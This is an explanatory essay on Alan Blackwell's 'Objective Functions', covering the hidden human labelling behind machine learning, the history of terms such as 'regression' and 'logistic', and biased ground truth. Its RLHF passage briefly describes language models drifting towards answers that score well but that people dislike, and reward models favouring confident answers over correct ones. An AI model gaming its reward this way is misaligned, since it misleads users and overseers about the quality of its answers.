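# Alan Blackwell's essay "Objective Functions: (In)humanity and Inequity in Artificial Intelligence"

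## The essay and the workshop it was written for

*Objective Functions: (In)humanity and Inequity in Artificial Intelligence* is a short essay on machine learning by Alan Blackwell, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge. It appeared in 2019 in the anthropology journal *HAU: Journal of Ethnographic Theory* (volume 9, issue 1, pages 137–146). Blackwell wrote it for anthropologists and historians of science. He argues that the apparent intelligence of an AI system comes from people, because the programs repeat judgments that people have already made, and that the AI industry then presents the output as objective.

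Blackwell is an engineer by training. According to his University of Cambridge biography, he has designed programming languages since 1983 and done AI research since 1985, and is now Professor of Interdisciplinary Design in the Department of Computer Science and Technology. He began his career in New Zealand, his home country. According to his profile on Researchr, a website for academic conferences, his work has included a visual programming language for controlling a cement plant in Wellington and, later, software for emergency response systems on two London Underground lines. He also holds degrees in psychology and comparative religion.

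The essay began as a contribution to the workshop "Science in the Forest, Science in the Past", held from 31 May to 2 June 2017 at the Needham Research Institute in Cambridge, a centre for the history of science in East Asia. The organisers were Geoffrey Lloyd, a historian of ancient Greek and Chinese science, and Aparecida Vilaça, an anthropologist who has worked since 1986 with the Wari' people of southwestern Amazonia. Lloyd and Vilaça (2020), in *Science in the Forest, Science in the Past*, list twenty-seven participants, most of them anthropologists, historians of science or specialists in China. Blackwell was the only one from a computer science department. The journal *HAU* published a set of the papers as a special issue, and the 2020 book reprints that issue in open access, with Blackwell's essay as chapter 9.

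Lloyd and Vilaça wanted the participants to consider what follows when peoples have different ontologies, or accounts of what exists. In the opening chapter Lloyd sketches two extreme positions. "Monists" hold that there is one world and that science reveals the truth about it. "Pluralists" hold that ontologies differ, and some of them add that nobody can judge an ontology from outside. If people do live in different worlds, a second problem is how they can understand one another.

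Lloyd uses fire as an example. For many ancient Greeks, *pur* was an element, a substance that formed part of compounds. For the ancient Chinese, *huo*, usually translated as "fire", was a phase or process, and one early text describes it as "flaming upward". Lloyd does not choose between the two accounts, but would ask what supports each in its own context. He also rejects the idea that the two sides cannot communicate, and he thinks people can still be wrong, since mosquitoes transmit malaria whatever anyone believes about it.

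In their epilogue, Lloyd and Vilaça use the essay by Blackwell, a computer scientist, to address both questions. They write that computing is one field where talk of many ontologies is fairly unproblematic, because AI engineers invent ontologies as part of their work. The essay also gave them an example of failed understanding within a single language, since engineers and philosophers can use the English phrase "objective function" to mean different things.

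### From the 2017 draft to the published text

Blackwell's paper for the workshop, *Objective Functions, Deep Learning and Random Forests* (2017), is still available on his Cambridge website. It links his subject to the workshop's theme with a pun that he called slightly facile. A random forest is a machine-learning method built from decision trees, which are branching diagrams where each fork is a choice and each leaf is a result. A single tree handles messy data poorly, so the method builds many trees, each fitted to part of the data. Blackwell says the hope is that one tree or another will prove useful, though in practice the method combines the trees' results by a vote or an average.

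From there he moved to real forests, particularly the New Zealand bush, with its looping vines, barbed plants and slippery mud. He used the bush to represent everything in experience that resists measurement, and also to explain how machine learning works. A walker lost in the bush climbs to a ridge, sees only as far as the next one, and has to decide where to go. Similarly, a learning program that improves its predictions by small steps may stop at a low summit because every nearby step leads down. To explain the role of answers supplied in advance, Blackwell added that the walker has a map in a pocket all along and consults it at every turn while pretending to be lost.

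The published essay includes none of this. It opens with the AI engineer, a dull figure at a keyboard who shares a profession with the inventors of fictional robots, such as Rotwang in Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*, Nathan in Alex Garland's *Ex Machina*, and Dr. Gall in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* Blackwell then adds passages on the Turing Test and on AlphaGo, the program that beat the human world champion at the board game Go. The change makes sense for an anthropology journal because the new opening treats AI engineers themselves as a culture to examine, whereas the draft had treated AI as a way of flattening rich experience. But the revision also drops the map in the pocket, Blackwell's plainest image for his central claim.

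In his summary, Blackwell says that he introduced the essay with two interlocking questions, one about mutual intelligibility and one about ontology. He did so in the draft, but the revised introduction published in the journal omits them, so journal readers first encounter the workshop's questions at the end of the essay.

He also softened his language for the published chapter. The draft's "exploited graduate student" who labels pictures became "hard-working". In the draft, stories about AI enrich corporations and "dehumanize" the people whose work they hide. In the chapter, they celebrate companies and "obscure" those people. He made one description more critical, though, by adding that the people behind the data, who are "more or less hidden from view" in the draft, are also "more or less rewarded" for what they contribute.

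### An engineer's reflection

Blackwell presents the essay as observation and reflection from inside AI engineering, not as a report of fieldwork. He names no field site and conducts no interviews. His evidence is his knowledge of the methods, the history of some technical words, a few questions typed into Google, and a remembered conversation with a researcher who had built a gender classifier. The contributors' note in the book mentions his fieldwork in Silicon Valley and among the technology companies and laboratories of Cambridge, but the essay presents none of it. In *Re:Generating the Tools of Knowledge*, a draft for the fourth workshop, seven years after the first, Blackwell (2024) still described himself as an engineer and neither a scientist nor an anthropologist.

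Blackwell writes with an insider's authority about how learning systems work. But his claim that researchers and entrepreneurs have no desire to credit the low-paid workers who label their data is about motives, and a reader would want interviews or company documents before accepting it as generally true.

To justify this kind of writing, Blackwell invokes Philip Agre, who earned a doctorate in AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1988 and later became a social scientist. In 1997 Agre drew on his own experience in AI to call for a "critical technical practice", meaning engineering that also questions its own assumptions. AI researchers in the 1980s commonly assumed that people act by carrying out plans. Agre kept detailed notes on his own chores, such as washing dishes, and came to think that people mostly improvise in response to familiar surroundings. His colleague David Chapman,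 with some help from Agre, then wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game without planning ahead. Agre later saw that Pengi represented its world from directly overhead, as if it had no body and no place in the scene, and so retained part of the picture of the mind he was trying to escape. He valued such failures because an engineer who gets stuck can trace the difficulty back to an assumption and build again.

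The idea still has followers. In *Making AI Philosophical Again* (2025), Masis reads Agre as treating AI as a mathematical form of philosophy, shaped by metaphors that could have been different. *Abstracted Away* (2026), a study in which AI researchers analyse their own experience of the field, also starts from Agre's complaint that the discipline rarely examines itself. Blackwell states on his research page, *Critical theory (Alan Blackwell's research theme)*, that technology designers should be prepared to work this way.

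The essay draws on Agre's view that an engineer can criticise engineering without leaving it. It also uses his observation that AI terms often have both a technical meaning and an everyday one, his favourite example being "planning". By Agre's standard, though, the essay is only half of a critical technical practice, because Blackwell questions the assumptions of machine learning but does not build a system that does without them.

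### Scores, labels and the Turing Test

*Artificial intelligence*, an anthropology encyclopedia entry by Cearns (2026), describes AI systems as using algorithms and large amounts of data to recognise patterns and make predictions. The main way of doing this now is machine learning, in which engineers build a program by adjusting its numbers to fit data instead of writing each rule by hand. In supervised learning, each example in the data comes with the right answer. This answer, such as "cat" or "happy", is the example's label, and usually a person has supplied it. Developers use the term "ground truth" for the labels they treat as correct.

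The Turing Test is much older than these methods. A machine passes it if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human. Blackwell is interested in why this is awkward for a science. The test concerns a relation between a person and a machine, but others must be able to measure and repeat a scientific result. Researchers therefore look for activities in which human skill is already scored, and board games are the obvious choice. Such a score can easily be turned into an objective function.

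An objective function is a formula that scores how well a system is doing. Engineers build the system to get the best score, which may be the highest or the lowest, depending on the formula. Blackwell calls the objective function "effectively a master specification" because it fixes what counts as success for the system. To see how much the choice of formula matters, suppose that a share costs 100, 102 and 104 on three successive days, and that two models have each produced predictions of those prices.

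| | Actual price | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 100 | 101 | 100 |
| Day 2 | 102 | 102 | 100 |
| Day 3 | 104 | 103 | 104 |
| **Total squared error** | | **2** | **4** |
| **Number of wrong days** | | **2** | **1** |

A common score is the total squared error: take each day's miss, multiply it by itself and add up the results. Model A misses by 1, 0 and 1, which gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Model B misses by 0, 2 and 0, which gives 4. Lower is better, so A wins. Now count the days on which each model was wrong. A was wrong twice and B once, so B wins. (Add up the misses without squaring them and the two models tie, at 2 each.)

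The prices and predictions are the same in every case, so which model is better depends on the score a person chose. Either choice can be reasonable. Squaring the errors gives large ones much more weight, which suits an investor who can absorb small errors but fears big ones. Counting the days the model was wrong suits someone who gains only when a prediction is exactly right.

Convenience also affects the choice of score. If Model B's prediction for the second day moves from 100 to 101, its squared error drops from 4 to 1, but its count of wrong days stays at 1. Squared error is more useful to a program that learns by small adjustments, because it registers small improvements that the count does not. Blackwell made this point in the 2017 draft, where he wrote that the function has to be suitable for guiding a search. Engineers may therefore train a system on one score and evaluate it on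 another.

In this example the right answers came from a market, but in much of supervised learning they come from somebody's opinion. If the data were photographs of faces instead of prices, the column of actual values would list what some person thought each face expressed, and a model that scored well would have learned to match that person's judgments.

### The argument in five steps

Blackwell does not number the steps of his argument, and he spreads them across the whole essay. The following is a reconstruction.

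1. Machine learning works by optimising a number, the value of an objective function.
2. That number usually compares the system's outputs with answers that people gave.
3. Those people are hidden from view and poorly rewarded.
4. Words such as "objective" lend the result an authority that it has not earned.
5. So AI replays human judgment, while credit and profit go to companies and blame can shift from those companies to their machines.

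The conclusion makes three claims, each with different support. The claim that AI replays human judgment, if it follows, follows from the first two premises alone, and it would hold however well known or well paid the people who labelled the photographs were. The claim about credit and profit also depends on the third premise, and the fourth helps to explain why so few people object. The claim about blame depends on a separate passage about self-driving cars near the end of the essay. Blackwell argues there that if a car counts as a moral agent, its makers can respond to an accident by saying that nobody did it.

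The second premise needs Blackwell's qualification "usually", because two of his leading examples, share prices and the game of Go, do not depend on paid labellers. A market sets the prices, and the rules of Go determine who has won.

The list leaves out "inhumanity" and "inequity", the two most striking words of the title, because Blackwell never defines them, and neither occurs in the body of the essay. The abstract on the journal's page does not explain them either, and it mentions neither workers nor pay, though "equitable technology" is among the keywords. Inequity presumably means the gap between people who earn pennies for labelling data and the companies that profit from the labels, and Blackwell's research page lists economic inequities among his concerns about AI since 2015. "(In)humanity" is harder to interpret than "inequity", because the brackets allow it to mean the human judgment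 inside the machine, the treatment of the people who supplied it, or both. The closest thing to an explanation is the draft's remark that stories about AI dehumanize hidden workers, but Blackwell replaced "dehumanize" with "obscure".

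## What "objective", "regression" and "logistic" mean

In the phrase "objective function", "objective" is a noun meaning "goal", as in "the objective of the mission". But the word can also be an adjective meaning "unbiased", and someone who hears it that way will think the function judges without bias. Blackwell accepts that "goal" is the correct technical meaning, but argues that the AI industry gains authority from the meaning "unbiased".

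The phrase "objective function" seems to come from military planning. Richard Cottle's encyclopedia entry *Objective Function* traces it to George Dantzig, the American mathematician who invented linear programming in 1947. Military logistical plans were then called programs, and planners followed ground rules to draw them up. Dantzig wrote down the conditions a plan had to meet and added a formula for choosing among the plans that met them. In an example from TU Delft's textbook chapter *Optimization origins*, a planner looks for a way to move as many soldiers as possible with the resources available, instead of planning to move 1,000.

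Suppose a workshop makes chairs that sell for £30 and tables that sell for £50. A chair takes one plank and one hour, and a table takes two planks and one hour. The workshop has 40 planks and 30 hours. For x chairs and y tables, the objective function is 30x + 50y, and the conditions are x + 2y ≤ 40 and x + y ≤ 30. Making only chairs brings in £900, and making only tables brings in £1,000. The best plan, 20 chairs and 10 tables, brings in £1,100. As with the scores in the share-price example, the formula is exact but reflects what somebody wants.

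Cottle adds that mathematicians had used such functions for centuries under other names or none. Current alternatives include "loss function" and "criterion function", neither of which sounds like a claim to be unbiased. In a review of the workshop papers for the journal *Aestimatio*, Paul Keyser, a software engineer with doctorates in physics and classics, suggests that "goal-function" would be clearer. Keyser later published a version of the review as *Understanding the Science of Other Cultures* (2021).

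### Who hears the wrong meaning?

Blackwell concedes that any expert, if pressed, would say that the technical term "objective" has nothing to do with objectivity. Keyser agrees that practitioners don't usually use it ambiguously. Blackwell thinks the confusion arises because many computer scientists know little about the theory of knowledge and many philosophers know little about engineering, so the two groups misunderstand each other.

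That is plausible for a seminar, but less convincing as an account of an industry. Blackwell accuses AI companies of claiming authority through the double meaning, yet he quotes no company doing so. Customers and newspaper readers seldom see the phrase "objective function". His claim could be tested in German, where the term is *Zielfunktion*, literally "goal function", and has no double meaning. If German speakers trust AI scores as readily as English speakers do, the pun can't explain much of that trust. Blackwell doesn't attempt this comparison.

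There is better evidence that technology companies value being thought objective. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) draws on interviews to describe a culture in which AI ethics work is seen as "subjective" and has lower status than engineering, which is seen as objective or rational. This supports Blackwell's view that the label "objective" brings authority. But the authority belongs to engineering in general, and engineers would presumably keep it if they said "loss function" instead of "objective function".

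Fieldwork could help settle the matter. The blog CaMP Anthropology describes a dissertation, "The Objective Function", whose author worked in a research lab and studied how machine-learning systems acquire authority as they move from one field to another.

### One number for many values

In *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, Kloumann and Tygert (2020) reach a conclusion close to Blackwell's, but their argument doesn't depend on anyone misunderstanding the phrase "objective function". They argue that people hold different values, and that no scalar (a single number) can represent them all.

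Their main example is fairness. Some people want equal treatment, such as laws that don't distinguish northerners from southerners, while others want equal outcomes, such as the same average earnings for both groups. These aims generally conflict, so anyone who writes a formula for fairness has to favour one or set a trade-off between them. An engineer can understand the term "objective function" perfectly and still take a side without noticing.

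Optimizing a single score can also give odd results when no moral question is involved. Suppose a statistician measures three unrelated quantities once each, with the same amount of random error (a variance of 1), and gets 3, 1 and 2. If the score is the total squared error across all three, a method that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961 does better on average than using the measurements themselves as the estimates. It multiplies every measurement by the same factor, which depends on all three, so each measurement affects the estimates of two unrelated quantities. Here the factor is 1 − 1/(9 + 1 + 4), or about 0.93, and the estimates become 2.79, 0.93 and 1.86.

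Kloumann and Tygert find this bizarre and conclude that one number is not enough. A statistician could fairly reply that the method does exactly what is needed to score well, and that anyone who cares about each quantity separately should choose another score.

Kloumann and Tygert accept that a score may be enough for a simple task, such as controlling a robot vacuum cleaner. For harder cases, they suggest setting boundaries and revising them quickly, much as a legal system does. Their argument against relying on scores is weaker where everyone agrees on what counts as success, as in a game of Go.

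### Regression and the average

Regression is a statistical method for predicting a number from other data. The name comes from Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who also coined the word "eugenics" for improving human populations through selective breeding. According to the University of St Andrews' *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (R)*, Galton was studying the weights of peas in 1877 when he described how offspring did not inherit all of their parents' peculiarities, and tended back towards the average of their ancestors. He first called this "reversion", and adopted the word "regression" in 1885.

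In 1886 Galton published a study of human height that covered 205 pairs of parents and more than 900 of their adult children. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, then took the average of each couple. The overall average was about 68¼ inches. The children of unusually tall or short couples differed from that average by about two-thirds as much as their parents did:

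predicted height of child = 68¼ + ⅔ × (parents' average − 68¼)

A couple averaging 71¼ inches were 3 inches above the overall average, so their children would be about 2 inches above it, at 70¼.

Blackwell infers from Galton's finding that machine learning predicts "the most mediocre explanation" once it has discounted the exceptions. But Galton's own formula predicts 70¼ inches for the tall couple, not the average of 68¼. A least-squares fit, which makes the total squared error as small as possible, estimates the average outcome *for a given input*, and that can be extreme if the input is extreme. For example, a line fitted to a list of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit predicts 212°F for 100°C, with no pull towards the average. Blackwell confuses the prediction method called regression with the pattern of the same name that Galton found in families.

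A better version of his complaint is that predictions vary less than real outcomes when the inputs explain only part of the outcome. In a straight-line fit with a correlation of 0.5 between input and outcome, for example, the predictions have half the spread of the outcomes. A model with little information about people will therefore predict that most of them are close to average, and its predictions will be poor for anyone who isn't.

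Later statisticians removed the biology from regression. Karl Pearson extended the idea from parents and children to any two correlated measurements. His colleague Udny Yule disliked the word's biological associations and proposed "characteristic lines" in 1897, but the name didn't catch on. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher rebuilt regression on the theory of measurement errors developed by Carl Friedrich Gauss, who died three decades before Galton's study of height. But Galton, Pearson and Fisher all supported eugenics, and Blackwell is right to connect its history with that of regression.

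### The logistic curve

Logistic regression predicts the probability that something belongs to a category. With a single input x, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bx)))

where p is the probability, e is about 2.718, and a and b are numbers that the program adjusts to fit the data. Suppose that x is a dose of insecticide and p is the probability that an insect dies. If a = −3 and b = 1, the results are:

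| Dose (x) | a + bx | Probability of death (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.98 |

At a dose of 3, e^0 is 1, so p is 1/2. At a dose of 5, e^(−2) is about 0.135, so p is 1/1.135, or about 0.88. The curve is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, as a probability must, whereas a sloping straight line would eventually leave that range.

To choose a and b, the program needs an objective function. A common one sums a penalty for each outcome, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that outcome. If an insect dies at a dose of 5, the penalty is 0.13. If it survives, the penalty is 2.13, because the model had given survival a probability of 0.12. The program looks for the a and b that make the total penalty smallest.

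Blackwell describes logistic regression as predicting a category, such as yes or no. Strictly, it gives a probability, and someone has to decide how high that must be to count as "yes". Cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.9 produce different mistakes, so choosing between them means deciding which mistakes are worse. This choice supports Blackwell's case because it is another human judgment behind an answer that looks mechanical. Keyser points out that programmers also exercise judgment when they draw up the list of possible categories.

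### Where "logistic" came from

Blackwell correctly traces the word "logistic" to Pierre-François Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, explains that Verhulst wanted to describe how a population grows when its size has a limit. He assumed that growth depends on the population already reached and the room left. If P is the population as a share of its maximum, the rate of growth is βP(1 − P), where β is a constant. The rate is 0.09β when P is 0.1, rises to 0.25β when P is 0.5, and falls back to 0.09β when P is 0.9. The result is the same S-shaped curve, with time in place of the dose. Verhulst published it in 1838 and named it in 1845. One of his estimates put Belgium's maximum population at 6.6 million, but the country had 10.2 million people by the time Cramer wrote.

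Blackwell says that Verhulst's word "logistic" referred to logarithms. That is a reasonable guess, but Cramer reports that Verhulst gave no explanation, and the University of St Andrews' *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (L)* offers the connection only as a presumption. Blackwell could have added that, according to the same page, "logistic" was a popular name for mathematical logic for a few decades after a philosophy congress in 1904, so there is a historical basis for hearing "logical" in the word.

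Blackwell's claim that the term "logistic regression" first appeared in the eugenics literature is less well supported. His source is a 1947 article by J. B. S. Haldane and Cedric Smith in the *Annals of Eugenics*, "A simple exact test for birth-order effect", which Cramer never mentions. According to Cramer, a 1943 publication by Edwin Wilson and Jane Worcester was probably the first to use the curve in bio-assay, the measurement of a drug or poison by its effect on living things. In 1944 the medical statistician Joseph Berkson proposed the curve as an alternative to the normal curve, then the standard choice, and coined the word "logit". The University of St Andrews page cites a 1958 article by the statistician David Cox in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* for the full phrase "logistic regression".

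An earlier use of the phrase could turn up, but the curve, its name and its use for yes-or-no outcomes all came before 1947. Judging by its title, the 1947 article is about a test of whether birth order matters, not a method for predicting probabilities, so it isn't about regression.

We also can't tell from the journal's name what kind of work it published. *A new estimate of the linkage between the genes for colourblindness and haemophilia* (Haldane and Smith, 1947), in the same volume, addressed an ordinary question in human genetics. But the name does have troubling associations. According to a notice with the journal's online archive, reproduced on a page for Fisher (1935), prejudice against racial, ethnic and disabled groups often pervaded the work of eugenicists.

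### Does a eugenic origin matter?

Keyser calls the eugenics point "something of a red herring", because a mathematical technique doesn't depend on its early uses. He cites Cramer in support, but still accepts that logistic regression originated in eugenics, a claim he could have used Cramer's history to correct.

His objection is sound but limited. Galton's use of regression to study families doesn't make a regression that predicts the strength of cement any worse. If a logistic model produces unfair results for people, the cause will be its data, its categories or its cut-off, and these would be just as bad if every statistician in this history had opposed eugenics.

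The best reply is that Blackwell is criticising the vocabulary, not the mathematics. He objects that words like "objective" and "logistic" make a practical calculation sound like a foundation for knowledge. This objection doesn't depend on whether "logistic" came from eugenics or from a Belgian population forecast, since neither has much to do with logic. His mistake about 1947 therefore barely weakens his main point, but it does mean that the mention of eugenics makes logistic regression seem suspect without supporting his argument.

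The idea of intelligence is a stronger link between AI and eugenics. Stephen Cave, in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), argues that people long used claims about intelligence to justify the power of men over women, of colonisers over the colonised, and of one supposed race over another, and that this history still affects how people think about AI. This history is a good reason to be wary of any system that ranks human beings, including the classifier of likely criminals that Blackwell imagines. That concern applies whatever formula the system uses, and it doesn't extend to other uses of the same formula, such as fitting a logistic curve to doses of insecticide.

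## The human judgments behind a machine's answers

In supervised learning, the objective function compares a model's outputs with the ground-truth labels. Engineers sometimes call the function an "oracle" because it determines which of two models is better. Blackwell remarks that judging the models is far easier for someone who already knows the answers. He says these answers often come from thousands of people who were paid pennies to supply them.

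Many of those people worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that opened in 2005. Customers, called requesters, split a large job into thousands of small tasks, such as naming the animal in a photograph, and paid crowdworkers for each one. Amazon took the name from a hoax, a chess-playing "machine" with a human player hidden inside.

Suppose crowdworkers label 1,000 photographs of animals. Engineers train a model on 800 of them and test it on the other 200. If the model's answer matches the workers' label 190 times, the engineers will report an accuracy of 95%. But that figure measures how often the model agrees with the workers. If the workers called every mule a horse, a model that did the same would score better than one that correctly identified mules. Blackwell argues that such a program can seem human because its answers came from humans.

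He calls the AI industry a "subjectivity factory", meaning that it collects people's judgments, replays them through machines and presents the results as objective. "Replays" is a little too strong, since the model also labels photographs that no worker has seen. It copies the workers' way of sorting animals, including their mistake about mules, and applies it to new photographs.

### How the workers became invisible

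Blackwell writes that the industry keeps the workers' identity secret, and that "this is the whole point". He cites Irani and Silberman's *Turkopticon* (2013), which makes a somewhat different argument. They had studied Mechanical Turk for four years while running a service for its workers, and they thought the software itself kept workers out of sight. A requester could send out tasks through a web form, or straight from a program, and receive the answers as if from any other online service. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, promoted Mechanical Turk in 2006 as "human-as-a-service".

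Irani and Silberman argue that this arrangement let requesters see themselves as builders of new technology rather than employers. That could happen without anyone concealing a name. One large requester told Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the task had paid, which sounds more like indifference than secrecy.

The platform's rules could also affect the labels. A requester could refuse to pay for an answer and still keep it. Some requesters gave the same task to several workers and rejected any answer that differed from the majority's. Each rejection lowered a worker's approval rating, and a low rating cut off access to other tasks. If three of five workers call a photographed face happy and two call it sad, the ground truth becomes "happy", and the two dissenters may go unpaid. A worker who needs the money has a reason to guess what most people will say, even if she sees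 something else, so the finished labels will hide some of the disagreement.

When Irani and Silberman asked workers what a "bill of rights" should contain, 35 of the 67 who replied complained that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly, and 26 wanted faster payment. In response, Irani and Silberman built Turkopticon, a browser extension that let workers review requesters.

Irani's (2025) history of the project, *Turkopticon*, describes how workers began to run it after 2019. Sherry Stanley, the first worker to be its lead organiser, wrote publicly that the AI industry gave workers neither fair pay nor credit. Her complaint supports Blackwell's view that others get the credit, although her identity was public.

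### Criminals, emotions and gender

Blackwell imagines a government agency that wants a program to classify people as criminals or not. Its engineers collect everything they can about convicted criminals and other people, including bank balances, shoe sizes and skin colour, and leave the program to select what is useful. He is more worried about the labels that mark people as criminals than about this information, because arrest records partly reflect what the police chose to do.

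In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 people, including 100 offenders. The police arrest 60 of the offenders in group A, 30 in group B, and no innocent people. A model trained on these arrests will estimate the risk of offending at 6% for group A and 3% for group B, though the true rate is 10% in both.

Testing will not expose the mistake if the test also uses arrests. The table below compares this model with one that outputs the true rate. It shows each model's total penalty over all 2,000 people, using the penalty described earlier for logistic regression, where lower is better.

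| Labels used in the test | Model reporting 6% and 3% | Model reporting 10% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 362 | 408 |
| Actual offences | 715 | 650 |

An engineer who has only the arrest records will therefore choose the wrong model over the right one. The error can also grow if the police respond by moving patrols from group B to group A. The following year, they might arrest 80 people in A and 15 in B. The next model's rates would then be 8% and 1.5%, even though the offenders' behavior had not changed.

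Blackwell illustrates the same circularity with a hypothetical case in which arrests correlate with dark skin, so the program recommends that the police arrest people with dark skin. He gives no real police system as an example because, he explains, the research literature seldom describes them.

With emotions, it is hard to decide what the label refers to. Researchers in affective computing, the branch of AI that deals with emotion, train programs to sort photographs of faces into happy and sad. A crowdworker can only say how a face looks, and the person in the photograph may not know how they feel either. An actor told to look happy provides a clear label, but a program trained on actors learns what performed happiness looks like.

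Blackwell says that researchers therefore consider physical measures of happiness, such as serotonin in the blood or a brain scan. These measures still depend on people's own reports, because somebody must first have asked people whether they were happy to discover that a chemical or a pattern of brain activity goes with happiness.

The gender case comes from a conversation that Blackwell describes more fully in his 2017 draft. A visiting postdoctoral researcher was training a classifier on photographs that crowdworkers had labelled male or female. He was pleased with its accuracy and suggested that it might one day serve as an independent and objective guide to gender. But the classifier had learned from the crowdworkers' impressions, so it could not be independent of them. When Blackwell wondered how it would classify a transgender person, the researcher saw no problem. He thought it would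 give the person's "real" gender, which one could establish from the body if necessary.

This reply introduces a second ground truth. The classifier had never learned from chromosomes or medical examinations, so even if the researcher was right about what gender is, his program measured only what strangers guess from a photograph.

Bodies are also harder to classify than Blackwell's acquaintance assumed. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, points out that many human bodies don't fit easily into two categories, and that medical institutions have had to decide how to classify them. Zajko also reports that image classifiers frequently treat everyone as either male or female, so the acquaintance's assumption was not unusual.

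### Can engineers correct the labels?

An engineer might reply that all this comes from faulty data. Zajko describes a public argument in 2020 about a program that turned low-resolution pictures of non-white people, including Barack Obama, into white faces. The prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun responded that machine-learning systems are biased when their data is biased. On that view, Blackwell has found a technical problem that better data would solve.

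In the arrest example the remedy works. If engineers know that the police catch 60% of offenders in group A and 30% in group B, they can divide each reported risk by the share caught:

group A: 6% ÷ 0.6 = 10%

group B: 3% ÷ 0.3 = 10%

But engineers can't find those two shares in the arrest records. They have to use another source, such as an anonymous survey about offending, and trust it more than the arrests. If members of one group are more reluctant to admit to offences, the correction will introduce a new error. Engineers can still make progress, because comparing two sources with different weaknesses can reveal mistakes in both, but they are still relying on human judgment, even if it is better than before.

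Correction is harder when people disagree about what the right label would be, as they do about gender. It may also fail to address the complaint. Zajko distinguishes bias that makes a system inaccurate from bias that is simply undesirable. A program that guesses from someone's job that he is a man may well be accurate if men dominate the occupation. Zajko uses "unequal ground truth" for cases where the labels correctly describe an unequal society. More accurate data won't help in these cases, because the engineers first need to decide which of society's patterns they are willing to reproduce.

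### Answers taken from text

Blackwell then asks how an objective function could work for text, and presents two exchanges with what he calls an advanced artificial intelligence. He asks why Juliet dies, and the computer answers that she sees Romeo dead beside her and realises from an empty vial that he has taken poison. He asks what Donald Trump will do next, and it answers that Trump looks likely to be a controversial and unpredictable president. Blackwell reveals that he typed both questions into Google and copied sentences from the results. The answers sound human because people wrote them, probably a study-guide writer and a political journalist.

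He had also tidied up the exchanges. Without thinking, he knew where to type, ignored the Google logo and skipped an irrelevant advertisement. Harry Collins and Martin Kusch, who study what people and machines can do, call this work "repair". Users make up for a machine's failings, then credit it with the intelligence they supplied.

These examples pass for answers because a helpful reader fills in what is missing, and the reader does more of this than Blackwell mentions. The sentence about Juliet stops before her death, so the reader has to remember that she kills herself. The sentence about Trump doesn't name anything he will do.

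Blackwell credits the people who wrote the web pages but overlooks the people who help to rank them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a trade union at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, quotes Kirn Gill II, a search quality rater. Gill compares the results of two versions of Google's search algorithm and ranks them by how well they meet the user's needs. Such ratings are labels, and they fit Blackwell's account of hidden judgment better than the example he chose.

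His other text example is autocompletion. When he typed "It is a tr", Google offered "It is a truth universally acknowledged", from the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, without naming Jane Austen. Blackwell suggests that one might call such a system an "intelligent" plagiarist, though he would not say so when Google completes "How may I" with "assist you", a cliché that belongs to nobody. The omission does Austen little harm because so many readers know the line, but it would do more harm to a writer with few readers, since hardly anyone would notice it.

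Autocompletion also suggests an answer to Blackwell's question about objective functions, though he doesn't spell it out. Engineers can take any text, hide the next word from the program, and score the program on the probability it gave to that word. After "It is a truth universally", the correct answer is "acknowledged", which Austen wrote in 1813. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, begin their training this way. Nobody has to pay crowdworkers for these labels, because writers have already provided them, mostly without knowing it.

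### Preferences as the objective function

A model that has only learned to continue text is not yet a good assistant. For example, it may follow a question with more questions because lists of questions are common in its training data. To improve it, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model of people's preferences serves as the objective function.

Workers read a request and two answers, and choose the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a separate program, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score. If it scores one answer 2 and another 0, the logistic function converts the gap into a probability of 0.88 that a person would prefer the first. The engineers adjust the reward model until it makes the workers' actual choices as probable as possible. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, usually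 with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Without that penalty, the language model can drift towards answers that score well but that people dislike.

This fits Blackwell's description more closely than most of his own examples do, because the formula that defines success is explicitly a prediction of human opinion. It also has the weakness of the arrest records, since people don't always prefer what is true. If workers tend to choose confident answers, the reward model will favour them whether or not they are right.

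Disagreement can disappear here too. Suppose 60% of workers prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The reward model can represent the split exactly by scoring A about 0.41 higher than B. But when engineers train the language model to earn the highest score, they push it towards A every time, including for users who would have preferred B.

It therefore matters who the workers are. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their methods, reports that for a 2022 study Anthropic hired workers, all in the United States and mainly through Mechanical Turk, and picked out the most prolific. It did not filter them by how often they agreed, so it avoided one of the pressures to conform that Irani and Silberman found. Of the workers, 68% were White, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's education. For its later Claude 3 model, Anthropic said it worked with "several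 data work platforms", which engaged and managed the workers.

### Who does the labelling now

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the platform once had more than 500,000 registered workers, and that most of those she met heard about the closure from one another. Kauffman worked on the platform full time after an illness and later became an organiser for Turkopticon. The labelling continues through other platforms and contractors.

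The most detailed recent figures on pay come from the United States. Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. A worker with the median wage and hours who waited three unpaid hours a week would earn $435 for 32 hours, or about $13.60 an hour. The researchers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may be over-represented.

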